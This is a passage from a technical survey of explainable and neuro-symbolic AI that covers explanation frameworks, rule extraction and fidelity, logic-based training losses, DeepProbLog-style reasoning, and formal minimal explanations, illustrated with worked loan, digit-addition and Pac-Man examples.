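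They propose to settle the old dispute with the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes how it physically carries them out. Marr's own example was bird flight, which can be explained at one level by aerodynamics and at another by feathers, muscles and bones.

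For the bank, the computational level concerns which applicants will repay and how well anyone could predict this from the form. The rule list and the network's two units belong to the algorithmic level, and the computer's chips to the implementation level. A formula does not show which level it belongs to. "Refuse above 40%" could describe the ideal policy or the steps a program carries out, and each claim would need different evidence.

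Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbols may explain neural networks mainly at the computational level. Language models learn from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems generate. Researchers can therefore partly explain why a model's sentences are grammatical by saying that it approximates English grammar, whatever happens inside it. They would need new evidence to show that symbols also take part in the processing, including experiments that change a network's internal representations. Causal abstraction is one way to organise such experiments. The network that appeared to have learned the three-gate equality program is a candidate for a symbolic account at the algorithmic level.

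This makes Smolensky's objection to a common account less damaging than it first appears. An approximate explanation can still be useful if it comes with the range in which it holds. But the computational level does little to explain errors. English grammar does not explain why one misspelling changed the answer, and a theory of sound lending does not explain why the bank's network approves someone at 42%. Debugging requires an account of the steps the system takes, and a network may not have a short symbolic one.

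### The person asking

The objection from psychology applies even to exact descriptions. Tim Miller's 2019 survey, first circulated in 2017 as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes people as asking why one thing (the "fact") happened instead of another (the "foil").

Suppose the refused applicant earns 2,000 a month and repays 900. Her sister also earns 2,000 but repays 700, and her brother earns 3,000 and repays 900. The rule list and the network both approve her siblings. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her sister, the answer is her repayments, but if she asks about her brother, it is her income. The refusal and the system are the same in both cases, so the explanation also depends on whom she compares herself with.

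What the listener already knows also matters. Tuckey, Russo and Broda (2020), in *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI*, give the example of a falling ball, which can be explained by saying that someone dropped it or by citing the law of gravity. The law doesn't help a physicist who wants to know who was careless, but a child who wants to know why things fall needs the law, not the fact that someone dropped the ball.

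The best reply is that a listener's interests can determine which true explanation to give, but cannot make a false one true. The applicant chooses whom to compare herself with, but once she has chosen her brother, it is a fact about the system that her repayments do not account for the difference between their cases. Formal accounts can take this comparison case, or foil, as an extra input, as the contrastive explanations of Mara and Omar did.

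Tailoring could still lead the bank to advise one applicant to earn more and another in exactly the same position to repay a debt. Both pieces of advice could be correct, but *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) warns that giving different explanations for identical cases may be unfair. The bank could avoid this by giving everyone the same true answers and letting each person ask further questions.

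But this reply only partly answers the objection. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples correctly answers a precise question, yet nobody can understand it. A definition of explanation that refers only to the system can rule out false explanations, but it cannot guarantee that a particular person will understand a true one.

### General frameworks and what they rule out

Several researchers have tried to include the listener in a general definition of explanation. A definition can easily cover every kind of system, so a better test is whether it excludes bad explanations.

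Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, separate explanation from interpretation. Interpreting means giving an object a subjective meaning, and each agent A, a person or a program, finds an object R interpretable to some degree I_A(R) between 0 and 1. Explaining a model M means producing another model M′ that behaves similarly and is easier to interpret. For a chosen set of inputs Z, there are two conditions:

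- M′ is admissible if the difference in performance between M and M′ on Z is below a threshold δ.
- M′ is clear to A if it has a representation R′ with I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε, where R is the original model's representation and ε is another threshold.

An explanation can fail the first condition on one set of inputs and pass it on another. Suppose the bank offers its rule list as an explanation of its network, and Z contains four applicants who earn 2,000, have no missed payments and repay 700, 850, 900 and 1,000. The rules refuse the last three, while the network refuses only the last two. Measured as the share of applicants on whom the models disagree, the difference is 0.25, so the explanation fails for any threshold up to 0.25. If Z contains only the applicants who repay 900 and 1,000, the difference is zero and the explanation passes. The choice of inputs therefore needs its own justification.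 Like any fidelity score, the difference measures only whether the models' outputs match.

The clarity condition is harder to apply. Ciatto and colleagues do not require I_A to be measurable, because other minds are mostly inaccessible. They care only about which of two objects an agent finds easier. Researchers could ask people to make that comparison, but the framework gives no procedure for it. The framework does allow an explanation to fail in conversation, when the recipient keeps asking for a different representation or more detail and the explainer has nothing left to add.

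Palacio and colleagues make a similar distinction but differ on which side of it can fail. They define an explanation as a process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts. The facts are low-level, such as a network's weights or gradients. Interpretation assigns a meaning to the description. Computing how much each pixel affects an output would be part of an explanation, while "the network recognises chickens by their beaks" would be an interpretation.

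In this framework, explanations are faithful by definition, because the method applies a well-defined function to true facts about the model. People can still draw false conclusions when they interpret an explanation, and the main requirement for interpretations is weak. Palacio and colleagues count interpretations as valid "as long as their statements cohere", so a valid interpretation could still be false.

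The framework Palacio and colleagues propose does rule some things out, however. They ask researchers to state what goes into an explanation method, what comes out, and whether the result has a causal meaning. They apply this to SHAP, a similar method called LIME, and MDNet, a medical imaging network that writes a diagnosis and highlights parts of the image for each word. They conclude that none of the three supports a causal interpretation. Their definition of explanation also requires a human recipient. When one program checks another's proof, they would call that verification, which seems right for the checker that confirmed the Pythagorean result.

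Tuckey and colleagues borrow their framework from James Overton's work on explanation in science. The framework sorts the parts of an explanation into data, entities, kinds, models and theories. For a neural network, the data are the recorded activations, and the entities are its particular neurons and weights. The kinds are general types such as "neuron", the models are the equations, and the theories include gradient descent. Users can ask why a part of the system has its value, and the answer lists the other parts that influenced it. They can then ask about one of those influences, and the answer gives the equation or rule that governs it.

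The same scheme covers Prolog, a logic programming language in which a statement is true because it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true. In the heating program, asking why the pump has failed would lead to rule 2 and its two conditions, which is likely to be a helpful answer. An answer of the same form is unlikely to help with the network that Tuckey and colleagues used for handwritten digits, which has layers of 784, 30 and 10 neurons and 23,820 links between them. Asking about one output neuron leads to 30 others, each of which leads to all 784 in the first layer.

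This framework includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful. Tuckey and colleagues acknowledge that their Prolog version does not follow the solver's computation exactly, but they consider this acceptable. They also assume that ordinary users would be comfortable with scientific explanations, and leave it to later studies to test that assumption.

In a 2021 paper, Adrian Erasmus and co-authors claimed that four existing theories of scientific explanation work for deep networks just as they do for natural phenomena. Under one of these, the deductive-nomological theory, an explanation derives an event from general laws and particular facts. The network's weights and the applicant's data imply an output of −0.2, so a correct printout of the arithmetic would seem to qualify as an explanation, but it is hard to see what it explains. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the claim that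 these theories carry over to networks and argues for making AI understandable instead.

The mechanistic theory, which Rabiza applies to deep learning, is more demanding because it requires researchers to break a system into relevant parts, such as neurons or circuits, and identify what each part does. For example, a researcher might suggest that unit B in the bank's network measures "debt pressure". Setting B to zero raises the output for the refused applicant from −0.2 to 1.2, so the bank would approve her, as the suggestion predicts. But B is also active for someone who earns 500 a month, has no debts and missed one payment, so the label is wrong even though it fitted the first case.

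Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, interprets explanations of AI in non-causal terms. Sufficient reasons fit this view well because they are claims about what follows from a function, and a single counterexample refutes them.

### Shared tests, different forms

Pluralists accept that no single kind of explanation serves all these purposes. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) distinguishes several types by what people want from them. Someone who wants stable generalisations about a model's behaviour needs an "Expectation-explanation", while someone who has to justify using the model needs a "Role-explanation", which places it in its social context. All the types rest on the idea that a cause is something one can manipulate to change an effect, and each identifies where someone could intervene to get the change they want.

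Even "cause" may be too varied to provide a uniform basis. *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares how different sciences use the word. In physics, equations can describe a closed system completely. Biology deals with open systems whose mechanisms act at several scales, and the social sciences have even less precise models. The paper nevertheless finds that the word has a common function of describing the mechanisms that matter most in the system under study. This supports the pluralists' combination of a shared purpose and different methods.

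Pluralism could let any failed explanation pass as a successful one of another type. A heatmap that does not show what caused an output could be relabelled as a general aid to understanding. To prevent this, whoever gives an explanation has to say beforehand which question it answers and what would show it to be wrong.

The refused applicant might want to know what to change. The explanation that cutting her repayments to 850 would reverse the refusal is wrong if the bank uses the rule list and right if it uses the network. An engineer's account of unit B is wrong if changing the unit does not have the predicted effect. The two explanations look nothing alike, but both predict the effect of a change, and people can test them in the same way on a rule list or a network.

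No such test can show whether 40% is a sensible limit, because that depends on evidence about borrowers and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

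## What does each way of combining logic and networks make explainable?

A bank can use rules to explain its network at three points. Extraction fits the rules to the network after training. Injection uses them during training to steer what the network learns. Explicit reasoning keeps them outside the network and applies them to its outputs every time the system runs. The rule "refuse when repayments exceed 40% of income" could appear in all three systems, but normally only explicit reasoning uses it to reach the answer.

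Stan and colleagues divide the literature in much the same way, but they call a system "hybrid" only if it reasons with symbols while running. They searched four databases for English-language work published between January 2017 and June 2025, and kept only papers from highly ranked journals and conferences. Software sorted 3,749 reports into 58 topics and picked 535 representative reports, of which 262 met the criteria. Experts added 11 more during peer review, for a total of 273.

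| Design | Studies | Share | 2020–2022 | 2023 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 79 | 29% | 37 | 35 |
| Injection | 71 | 26% | 18 | 42 |
| Hybrid | 123 | 45% | 46 | 69 |

Interest has moved towards building logic into networks. The shares are only a rough guide to how common each design is, because the selection favoured reports that differed from others on the same topic. The categories also overlap. For example, the review treats logic-tensor layers as injection but cites a main paper on them under hybrids.

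An earlier survey, *On the integration of symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques for XAI* (Calegari, Ciatto and Omicini, 2020), sorted methods by whether the logic and the network blend into one model or stay separate. That puts DeepProbLog, which runs a logic program on every input, in the same group as methods that use logic only during training. For explanation, it matters more whether the system still uses the rules when it answers.

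### Rules fitted to a trained network

Extraction usually takes three steps:

1. Run the trained network on many inputs.
2. Record its answers.
3. Fit a decision tree or a set of rules to those answers, ignoring the true outcomes.

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995, is an early example. It builds a decision tree whose tests can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". Other methods also examine the network's weights. None of these methods, including TREPAN, changes the network.

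The standard measure of success is fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Unlike accuracy, which measures how often answers are correct, fidelity counts agreement with the network even when the network is wrong. If the network wrongly rejects a good borrower's loan application, rules that also reject it score higher on fidelity but lower on accuracy.

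Suppose a tree agrees with the bank's network on 950 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. For the other 50, it gives reasons for a decision the network did not make. Those 50 may also be concentrated in one part of the tree. If one leaf holds 900 applicants and disagrees with the network on 18, while another holds 100 and disagrees on 32, almost a third of the people in the smaller leaf receive a wrong explanation. It therefore helps to report fidelity for each leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) does this, defining a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the network gives the same answer as the leaf.

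The tree and the network can agree on the other 950 for different reasons. Suppose the network refuses people by postcode, and whoever fitted the tree left postcodes out. Most people in the refused areas have heavy debts, so the tree's rule, "refuse when repayments exceed 40% of income", agrees with the network 95% of the time. Both refuse a woman whose repayments are 45% of her income. She pays off a loan and applies again with repayments at 30%, but the network refuses her again because of her postcode.

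"Repayments above 40%" is a sufficient reason for the network's refusal only if the network refuses every possible applicant with such repayments. Agreement on this woman's first application covered only one of those cases, so it could not show that the reason was sufficient.

A path through the tree thus explains the tree faithfully, but it explains the network only as well as the tree imitates it. State and colleagues explicitly require high fidelity when their tool is used on a network. The tool can also answer questions that leave out some of the inputs. In one example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid when the room temperature plus the warmth from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10, the tool's answer is that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Such questions are much harder to put to a large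 network directly.

Fidelity is easier to achieve near a single case, so some methods fit a separate "local" tree around each applicant. The rules from one applicant's tree may not hold for anyone else. For images, Stan and colleagues report that extracted rules tend to be either too large to read or limited to a small region of inputs.

### A combined design from Bologna

Extraction can also help find and correct errors. *Neuro-symbolic Computation for XAI* (Pisano, Ciatto and colleagues, 2020) proposes a unified model with three parts: a network, a knowledge base of rules and a logical reasoner. Extraction fills the knowledge base with rules that imitate the network, and the reasoner uses them to justify individual answers. Experts can inspect and change the rules, and injection then trains the network to follow the changes.

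They also suggest extracting two sets of rules, one from the original data and one from the network's answers. A difference between the two may point to something the network failed to learn.

To test the idea, they trained a network to tell Democrats from Republicans using the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 15 topics. It reached 95% accuracy on held-out records. One extracted rule classified a member as a Democrat if they had opposed a freeze on physicians' fees and supported the budget resolution. The rule looked right because a decision tree built from the voting data also singled out the vote on fees.

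They then trained a new network with a deliberately false rule, that anyone who opposed the freeze was a Republican. Its accuracy was 44%. All three rules extracted from the network were about Republicans, and two included opposition to the freeze, so the planted error was visible.

The experiment is more convincing than one that only produces plausible-looking rules, because there was a known error to find. But an error that spoils more than half the answers is easy to notice without rules. The published rules for the first network are also incomplete, since none covers a member who opposed both the freeze and the budget resolution. Pisano and colleagues give no fidelity score and acknowledge that they tested only one scenario.

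### Rules in the training loss

The false rule reached the network through its loss, the number that training tries to reduce. An ordinary loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Injection usually adds a penalty for breaking the rules:

total loss = task loss + λ × rule penalty

A larger λ makes the rules count for more against the data.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an alarm that should sound exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. Networks take data from a camera and a seismic sensor and output a probability for each of "burglary", "earthquake" and "alarm". If these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, the alarm probability is clearly too low.

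Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and co-authors introduced in 2018, turns this inconsistency into a number. It treats the outputs as independent probabilities and works out how likely they are to satisfy the rule. There are two ways to satisfy it:

- The alarm sounds and there is at least one cause: 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273.
- The alarm is silent and there is no cause: 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063.

The total is 0.336, and the penalty is its negative logarithm, 1.09. Raising the alarm output to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.19. Lowering the burglary output to 0.1 instead would cut it to 0.47, so the rule alone does not determine which output was wrong.

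Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez proposed in 2016, use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. Logical connectives become arithmetic, and training pushes the truth of each rule towards 1. In one common version, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The results can look odd if read as probabilities. If "burglary" has a truth of 0.5, then "burglary or burglary", which means the same thing, has a truth of 0.75.

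The penalty is used only during training. After that, the alarm network computes a number from the video and the sensor readings without applying the rule, so there may be no derivation to show. Its developers can report which rule they used in training, and anyone can check whether a particular set of outputs obeys it. But an alarm output that agrees with the burglary output could still depend on something else in the video, such as the lights being off. Marra and colleagues stress that a penalty also cannot guarantee that the network will obey the rule on future inputs.

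The same rule can instead define the alarm. The system then calculates the probability of an alarm from the other two outputs, as 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.91, without a separate alarm network. The result cannot contradict the rule, and the calculation explains the result.

Derkinderen and colleagues compared these two uses of logic on the task of deciding whether a 4×4 Sudoku grid made of digit images was valid. They measured average precision, which rewards ranking valid grids above invalid ones. It was 99.7% when probabilistic logic computed the answer and 52.7% when the same logic was in the loss, the same as for a plain network. Training took 54 seconds with logic computing the answer, 6 seconds with logic in the loss, and under 2 seconds for the plain network. They present this as a demonstration of their software and did not tune the weight of the logic penalty in the loss, so the result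 may well understate what injection can do. Stan and colleagues find that other studies report better robustness and a need for less data.

### When the network itself is the program

Injection can go further than a penalty by building rules into the network's structure. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a small example for a program with two rules and one fact. One rule derives C from A, the other derives C from B, and the fact is that A is true.

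Their network has a unit for each letter and one hidden unit, h. Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted inputs plus a fixed number, its bias, come to at least 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. A always outputs 1 and B always outputs 0. The hidden unit adds A and B and subtracts 1, and C takes the value of h minus 1. All units update at once. If (A, B, h, C) starts at (0, 1, 0, 1), the network runs as follows:

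1. The first update gives (1, 0, 1, 0). A is now true, as the program states.
2. The second gives (1, 0, 1, 1), so C has become true as well.
3. Further updates change nothing.

The final values are the program's conclusions, and the updates show that A becomes true before C. A faithful symbolic explanation is therefore possible even though the whole computation runs inside a network.

It is also fragile if training continues. Suppose the weight from B to h falls from 1 to 0.9. If B were true and A false, h would receive 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and output 0, so C would no longer follow from B. The rules would then describe only the network's starting point.

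Odense and d'Avila Garcez generalise the example into a common definition of what it means for a network to encode rules. Roughly, a mapping assigns logical information to each state of the network, and the states it settles into must together correspond to the truth assignments that satisfy the rules. Causal abstraction also maps states to symbols, but in these networks the mapping is part of the design.

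### Adding two digits

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and co-authors published in 2018, is the best-known system for explicit reasoning. It is usually tested on adding two handwritten digits shown as images. As *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes, a network maps each image to a digit and a rule adds the digits. Scallop, a later system, divides the work in the same way but uses a rule language based on Datalog, which comes from database research. In some newer systems, a language model calls a solver.

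Like the bank's hybrid, DeepProbLog works with probabilities instead of a single reading of each image. It multiplies the probabilities of the digits in each possible reading, then adds up the products for all readings that give the same answer, as *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Suppose the network reads each of two images as 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

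| Sum | Readings that give it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1+1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1+2, 2+1 | 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 |
| 4 | 1+3, 2+2, 3+1 | 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.33 |
| 5 | 2+3, 3+2 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| 6 | 3+3 | 0.09 |

The best answer is 4. Yet the likeliest single reading is 1+1, with a probability of 0.16, and it leads to 2.

A trace like MYCIN's would be misleading here. It might show that the first image is a 1, the second is a 3, and 1 + 3 = 4. Each step is valid, but this proof contributes only 0.12 of the answer's 0.33 probability. A user would reasonably conclude that the system had read a 1 and a 3, when it gave 1 + 1 a higher probability. A faithful explanation has to list all three proofs with their weights. It should probably also mention that, by the system's own figures, 4 is wrong two times out of three.

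Listing every proof soon becomes impractical. If two four-digit numbers add up to 9,999 and can begin with zeros, there are 10,000 proofs. Explanations therefore have to summarize the proofs, and a summary that omits most of the support should include the share it covers.

The calculation also assumes that the two readings are independent. If both images were copies of the same photograph, the only possible readings would be 1+1, 2+2 and 3+3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the most probable answer would be 2. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice and that other neuro-symbolic systems don't assume it. When a system does, the explanation should state the assumption, because it doesn't appear in any individual proof.

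As with the bank's scanned form, the proofs cannot explain how the network arrived at 0.4. The training data usually label only the correct sum, not the individual digits, so whether the symbol "1" even means a one needs a separate check.

### Named concepts

Digits are convenient symbols because everybody knows what they mean. For other tasks, someone has to choose the symbols. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and co-authors introduced in 2020, use named concepts as symbols. A network first predicts the concepts, and a second stage computes the answer from them alone. Developers usually train the first stage on examples that people have labelled with the concepts.

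Suppose such a model identifies birch leaves from two concepts, "toothed edge" and "triangular shape", using the score

3 × toothed + 2 × triangular − 4

and answers "birch" when the score is above zero. For one photograph the network outputs 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 2.7 + 1.6 − 4 = 0.3 and the answer is "birch". A botanist who sees that the edge is smooth can set the first concept to 0. The score drops to −2.4 and the answer changes. The explanation is faithful to the second stage, and the botanist can act on it without knowing anything about neural networks.

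The second stage can also be a network. In Logic Explained Networks, by Gabriele Ciravegna and co-authors (2023), a network takes concepts as inputs, training encourages it to use only a few of them, and a procedure then extracts a logical formula from it. For the birch score, the formula would be "toothed and triangular", because when each concept is either 0 or 1, the score is positive only if both are 1. But if both are 0.6, the score is 1.8 + 1.2 − 4 = −1, so the model rejects birch, whereas the formula accepts it once both values are rounded up to 1. Such a formula is an extracted explanation and needs its own fidelity score, even though the design is meant to be readable.

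A fixed set of rules avoids that gap. Valentin and colleagues tested one on photographs of leaves from 11 plant species. A network estimated each leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a decision tree used these to identify the species. The tree often needs only one or two features, which keeps its trace short. Their exact method identified 81% of the test leaves correctly, but they did not test an ordinary image classifier, so it is unclear whether using named features reduced accuracy.

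Every concept bottleneck is limited by its vocabulary. If birch and alder leaves differ in a way that nobody named, the second stage cannot use the difference, and no explanation will include it. Labelling concepts also takes work. Marra and colleagues describe versions that reduce this work by using pretrained language and vision models to label the concepts, but these versions can repeat those models' mistakes.

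### What explicit reasoning costs

Whether explicit reasoning lowers accuracy depends on how well the rules fit the task. It can raise accuracy on puzzles. On 4×4 Sudoku grids, Valentin and colleagues report 91% for their exact method, while a plain image network in an earlier study got about 52%, close to guessing. The rules of Sudoku completely define the right answer, so the network only has to learn to read digits. Rules for real-world decisions are rarely this complete. Stan and colleagues conclude that some hybrids lose "a few points" of accuracy on real-world data, but they do not calculate an average.

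A readable set of rules can also work very well under one interpretation of "and" and "or" and very badly under another. When Derkinderen and colleagues used probabilistic logic to add numbers, accuracy fell from 98% for one-digit numbers to 92% for four-digit ones. With a fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the smaller of two truth values, it fell from 64% to 0.3%, though the same fuzzy logic scored 99% on the Sudoku grids.

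Computing time is the more consistent cost. Adding up the probabilities of all the relevant readings is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, and nobody knows a fast method for that. Valentin and colleagues measured the reasoning time per training example for adding two numbers:

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
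| DeepProbLog | 0.48 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop, exact | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop, best proofs only | 0.02 s | 0.95 s | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 0.03 s | 0.48 s | 6.1 s | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 0.006 s | 0.03 s | 0.27 s | 1.9 s |
| A-NeSI | 0.03 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 0.01 s |

DPNL, their own method, fixes the digits one at a time and checks whether the answer is already settled. For example, two 3s in the same row of a Sudoku make the grid invalid whatever the other cells contain, so the search can skip every way of filling them in. But the search can still become too large on bigger grids. A 9×9 grid has 10⁸¹ possible readings, and the exact version of DPNL timed out on grids of that size as well.

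Rewriting the rules sometimes helps more. Derkinderen and colleagues note that adding numbers column by column and carrying, as children learn to do, needs a far smaller calculation than treating each pair of numbers as a separate case. It also gives a trace that people recognise. Few problems have such a convenient structure. *DeepProofLog* (2025) instead treats building a proof as a series of decisions. For addition, one version is as accurate as exact systems and trains much more efficiently than exact or approximate ones.

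Other ways of saving time affect what the system can explain. Scallop can keep only the k most probable proofs of each answer, which limits the number of proofs but not how much probability the system discards. In the digit example, k = 1 leaves 0.16 for the sum 2 and 0.12 for the sum 4, so the system answers 2. Its trace, 1+1, is faithful to that calculation, but the full calculation gives a different answer. With k = 2, the sums 3 and 4 tie at 0.24, and 4 does not win until k = 3.

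If DPNL stops early, it can still give a lower and an upper limit on the probability of an answer. Suppose it has examined every case in which the first image is a 1 or a 3. It has found two proofs, 1+3 and 3+1, so the probability that the sum is 4 is at least 0.24. The unexamined cases have a total probability of 0.3, so the probability cannot exceed 0.54. An explanation can give both limits along with the two proofs, so the user knows how much the remaining cases could change the result.

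A-NeSI is by far the fastest on long numbers because it trains further neural networks to approximate the reasoning instead of working through the proofs. With eight digits, its best version reached 70% accuracy, close to the 72% that DPNL reached when stopped early, with results that varied widely between runs. With four digits and equally short training, A-NeSI reached at most 66%, compared with 83% for DPNL, though it reportedly reaches 93% after much longer training. One version uses a symbolic check to exclude impossible readings, but the probabilities still come from a network, so the reasoning part of the system, which was supposed to be readable, now needs an explanation too.

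## Do explanations shrink when perception and reasoning are separated?

The trace of a hybrid does not explain how its network read the input, and a sufficient reason made of pixels can be huge and slow to compute. Sushmita Paul and co-authors try to deal with both problems in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Their method is for hybrids in which a network turns each image into a symbol separately and a symbolic program computes the answer from the symbols. It works backwards:

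1. Find a minimal set of symbols that guarantees the answer.
2. For each symbol in that set, find a minimal set of pixels that guarantees that the network outputs it.

The explanation consists of all these pixels. If the first step leaves an image out, nobody has to explain how the network read it.

### Comparing two handwritten numbers

One of their examples asks whether a three-digit binary number is greater than another, where each digit is a handwritten image. The top row shows 000 (zero) and the bottom row 101 (five), so the answer is no. If the network reads the digits as a, b, c and x, y, z, the program answers yes when

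4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z

To explain the answer "no", the method treats this inequality as a condition that must hold. The six readings contradict it, so the method looks for their smallest minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a = 0 and x = 1. These two readings make the top number at most 3 and the bottom number at least 4, whatever the other four images show. The second step then explains only why the network read the first image in each row as it did.

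This comparison has four other minimal reasons, each with three readings. One is {a = 0, b = 0, c = 0}, since zero is not greater than any possible number. The others are {a = 0, b = 0, z = 1}, {b = 0, c = 0, x = 1} and {b = 0, x = 1, z = 1}. So b appears in four of the five minimal reasons but not in the smallest one. Cuartas Granada and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with this one, describe a score that would show this, the proportion of minimal reasons that contain a given feature. Here b scores 0.8, a and x 0.6, c and z 0.4, and y 0. The smallest reason is correct, but a user who concluded that the four images it omits were irrelevant would be wrong about b, c and z.

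### Six tasks on a laptop

Paul and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. Two compare binary numbers, and three check whether a row of digits fits a pattern. The sixth is based on Pac-Man. A 5×5 grid contains an actor, a flag and eight ghosts, and the system has to find the length of the shortest ghost-free path from the actor to the flag.

The hybrids use Scallop for reasoning and very small neural networks for processing images. The digit network has two hidden layers of 10 units, and the Pac-Man network has one layer of 128. The purely neural models process the whole image at once and need far more units, up to 7,500 in a single layer. These models were too large for the verifier, Marabou, to explain in a reasonable time, so Paul and colleagues explained them with SHAP. They also ran SHAP on each complete hybrid, treating it as a black box.

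| Task | Pixels | Test accuracy, hybrid / neural | Hierarchical reason, guaranteed | SHAP on neural model | SHAP on whole hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare numbers, 6 images | 4,704 | 99.9% / 98.5% | 1,413 (2 min) | 2,687 (7 s) | 430 (9 min) |
| Compare numbers, 8 images | 6,272 | 99.9% / 96.8% | 1,130 (2 min) | 3,558 (4 s) | 459 (21 min) |
| First pattern, 6 images | 4,704 | 99.5% / 99.1% | 571 (50 s) | 2,679 (8 s) | 406 (9 min) |
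| First pattern, 8 images | 6,272 | 99.5% / 95.9% | 885 (1 min) | 3,550 (8 s) | 435 (17 min) |
| Second pattern, 10 images | 7,840 | 99.8% / 96.7% | 1,422 (3 min) | 4,474 (10 s) | 435 (26 min) |
| Pac-Man path | 10,000 | 100% / 89.2% | 1,617 (8 min) | 7,038 (5 min) | 456 (20 h 46 min) |

The last three columns give the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to compute it. The hierarchical reasons hold for any change to the remaining pixels, however large. On Pac-Man they covered 16.17% of the pixels. SHAP covered 70.38% on the neural model and 4.56% on the hybrid.

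The published figures do not always agree. One table gives 1,413 of 4,704 pixels, which is 30%, but a second gives 23.1% for the same task. According to the text, the SHAP explanations of the neural models cover nearly a third of the input, but the tables give 57 to 70%.

Splitting the system makes the guaranteed reasons practical to compute because it takes fewer verifier queries, each on a smaller network. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) describes VeriX, a leading tool, as making one query per pixel. At that rate, a whole Pac-Man grid would take 10,000 queries to a large network. The hierarchical method has to explain 4.4 of the 25 cells on average, which would take about 1,800 queries, each to a tiny network.

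### Where the reduction comes from

Those 4.4 cells contain 1,776 pixels, and 1,617 of them are in the explanation. The first step removes 82% of the picture, but the second removes only 9% of what is left, so an explanation of why the network detected a ghost in a cell is nearly the whole cell. If the guarantee only has to hold for inputs close to the original, the Pac-Man explanation shrinks to 10.33% of the picture, which is still 58% of the pixels in the chosen cells. The second step removes more on the digit tasks. For the six-image pattern, the average explanation covers 1.4 images and about half of their pixels.

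Explanations shrink mainly because the rules often need only a few symbols. The first pattern requires a row to start with 1, so the first image alone explains why a row starting with 0 is rejected. In the path puzzle, the explanation always needs the positions of the actor and the flag, plus enough ghosts to block every shorter path. A task that depended on every symbol, such as summing all the digits in a row, would gain almost nothing from the first step.

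The size of an explanation also depends on the question. In their worked example, Paul and colleagues explain why the shortest path is at least five steps long. To explain why it is exactly five, they would also have to fix the four cells along some five-step path as free of ghosts.

### The smallest explanation was the worst

Of the three methods in the table, SHAP on the whole hybrid gave the smallest explanations for every task, but Paul and colleagues judged that they made no sense. The pixels in these explanations were scattered over all the images, including images that could not affect the answer. The average explanation stayed between 406 and 459 pixels while the input grew from 4,704 to 10,000, which suggests that explanation size depended more on SHAP's settings than on the decisions.

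A few hundred pixels chosen in this way come with no guarantee, and SHAP can assign importance to irrelevant features, as it did in the two-feature model. For another type of network, *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) proves that minimal sufficient reasons contain only inputs with a non-zero connection to the hidden layer.

*EXP-CAM* (2025) nevertheless treats compactness as a merit. Its method keeps 1 to 2% of the pixels in a handwritten digit while preserving the network's answer and its confidence. The paper presents this as an improvement on sufficient reasons, which usually cover large regions. But the method preserves the answer only when the other pixels are switched off, which is a much weaker guarantee than preserving it whatever values those pixels take. Comparing explanations by size is fair only when they offer the same guarantee. Boumazouza and colleagues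 state this condition explicitly, calling a smaller explanation strictly better provided it remains sufficient.

Even a minimal explanation may not be the smallest one possible. On a network that recognises traffic signs, their approximate method returned 322 features on average, while the minimal sets from VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, averaged 338. A larger explanation can also be easier to understand. *Beyond L₂* (2026) describes work that groups pixels into image segments for this reason, even though this makes the explanations bigger.

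The verdict on SHAP is harder to accept for the neural models. In one pattern task, SHAP gave the most weight to the first and last digits, and Paul and colleagues object that common sense makes the first digit irrelevant. The first digit is irrelevant to the rule, but the network does not run the rule and gets about 3% of the test cases wrong, so it may be using that digit. If so, SHAP found a fault in the network. The objection is stronger against SHAP on the hybrid, where the rule computes the answer.

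The hierarchical explanations look sensible partly because Paul and colleagues chose the order in which the search frees pixels. They freed pixels far from the centre and dark pixels first, because they knew that the bright strokes of a digit matter. A search that freed pixels from the top of an image downwards would instead keep mostly pixels near the bottom. The order affects which minimal reason the user sees, but not whether it is sufficient. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, start from the related problem that people can find logical explanations hard to read and therefore hard to use.

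### Is the combined explanation minimal?

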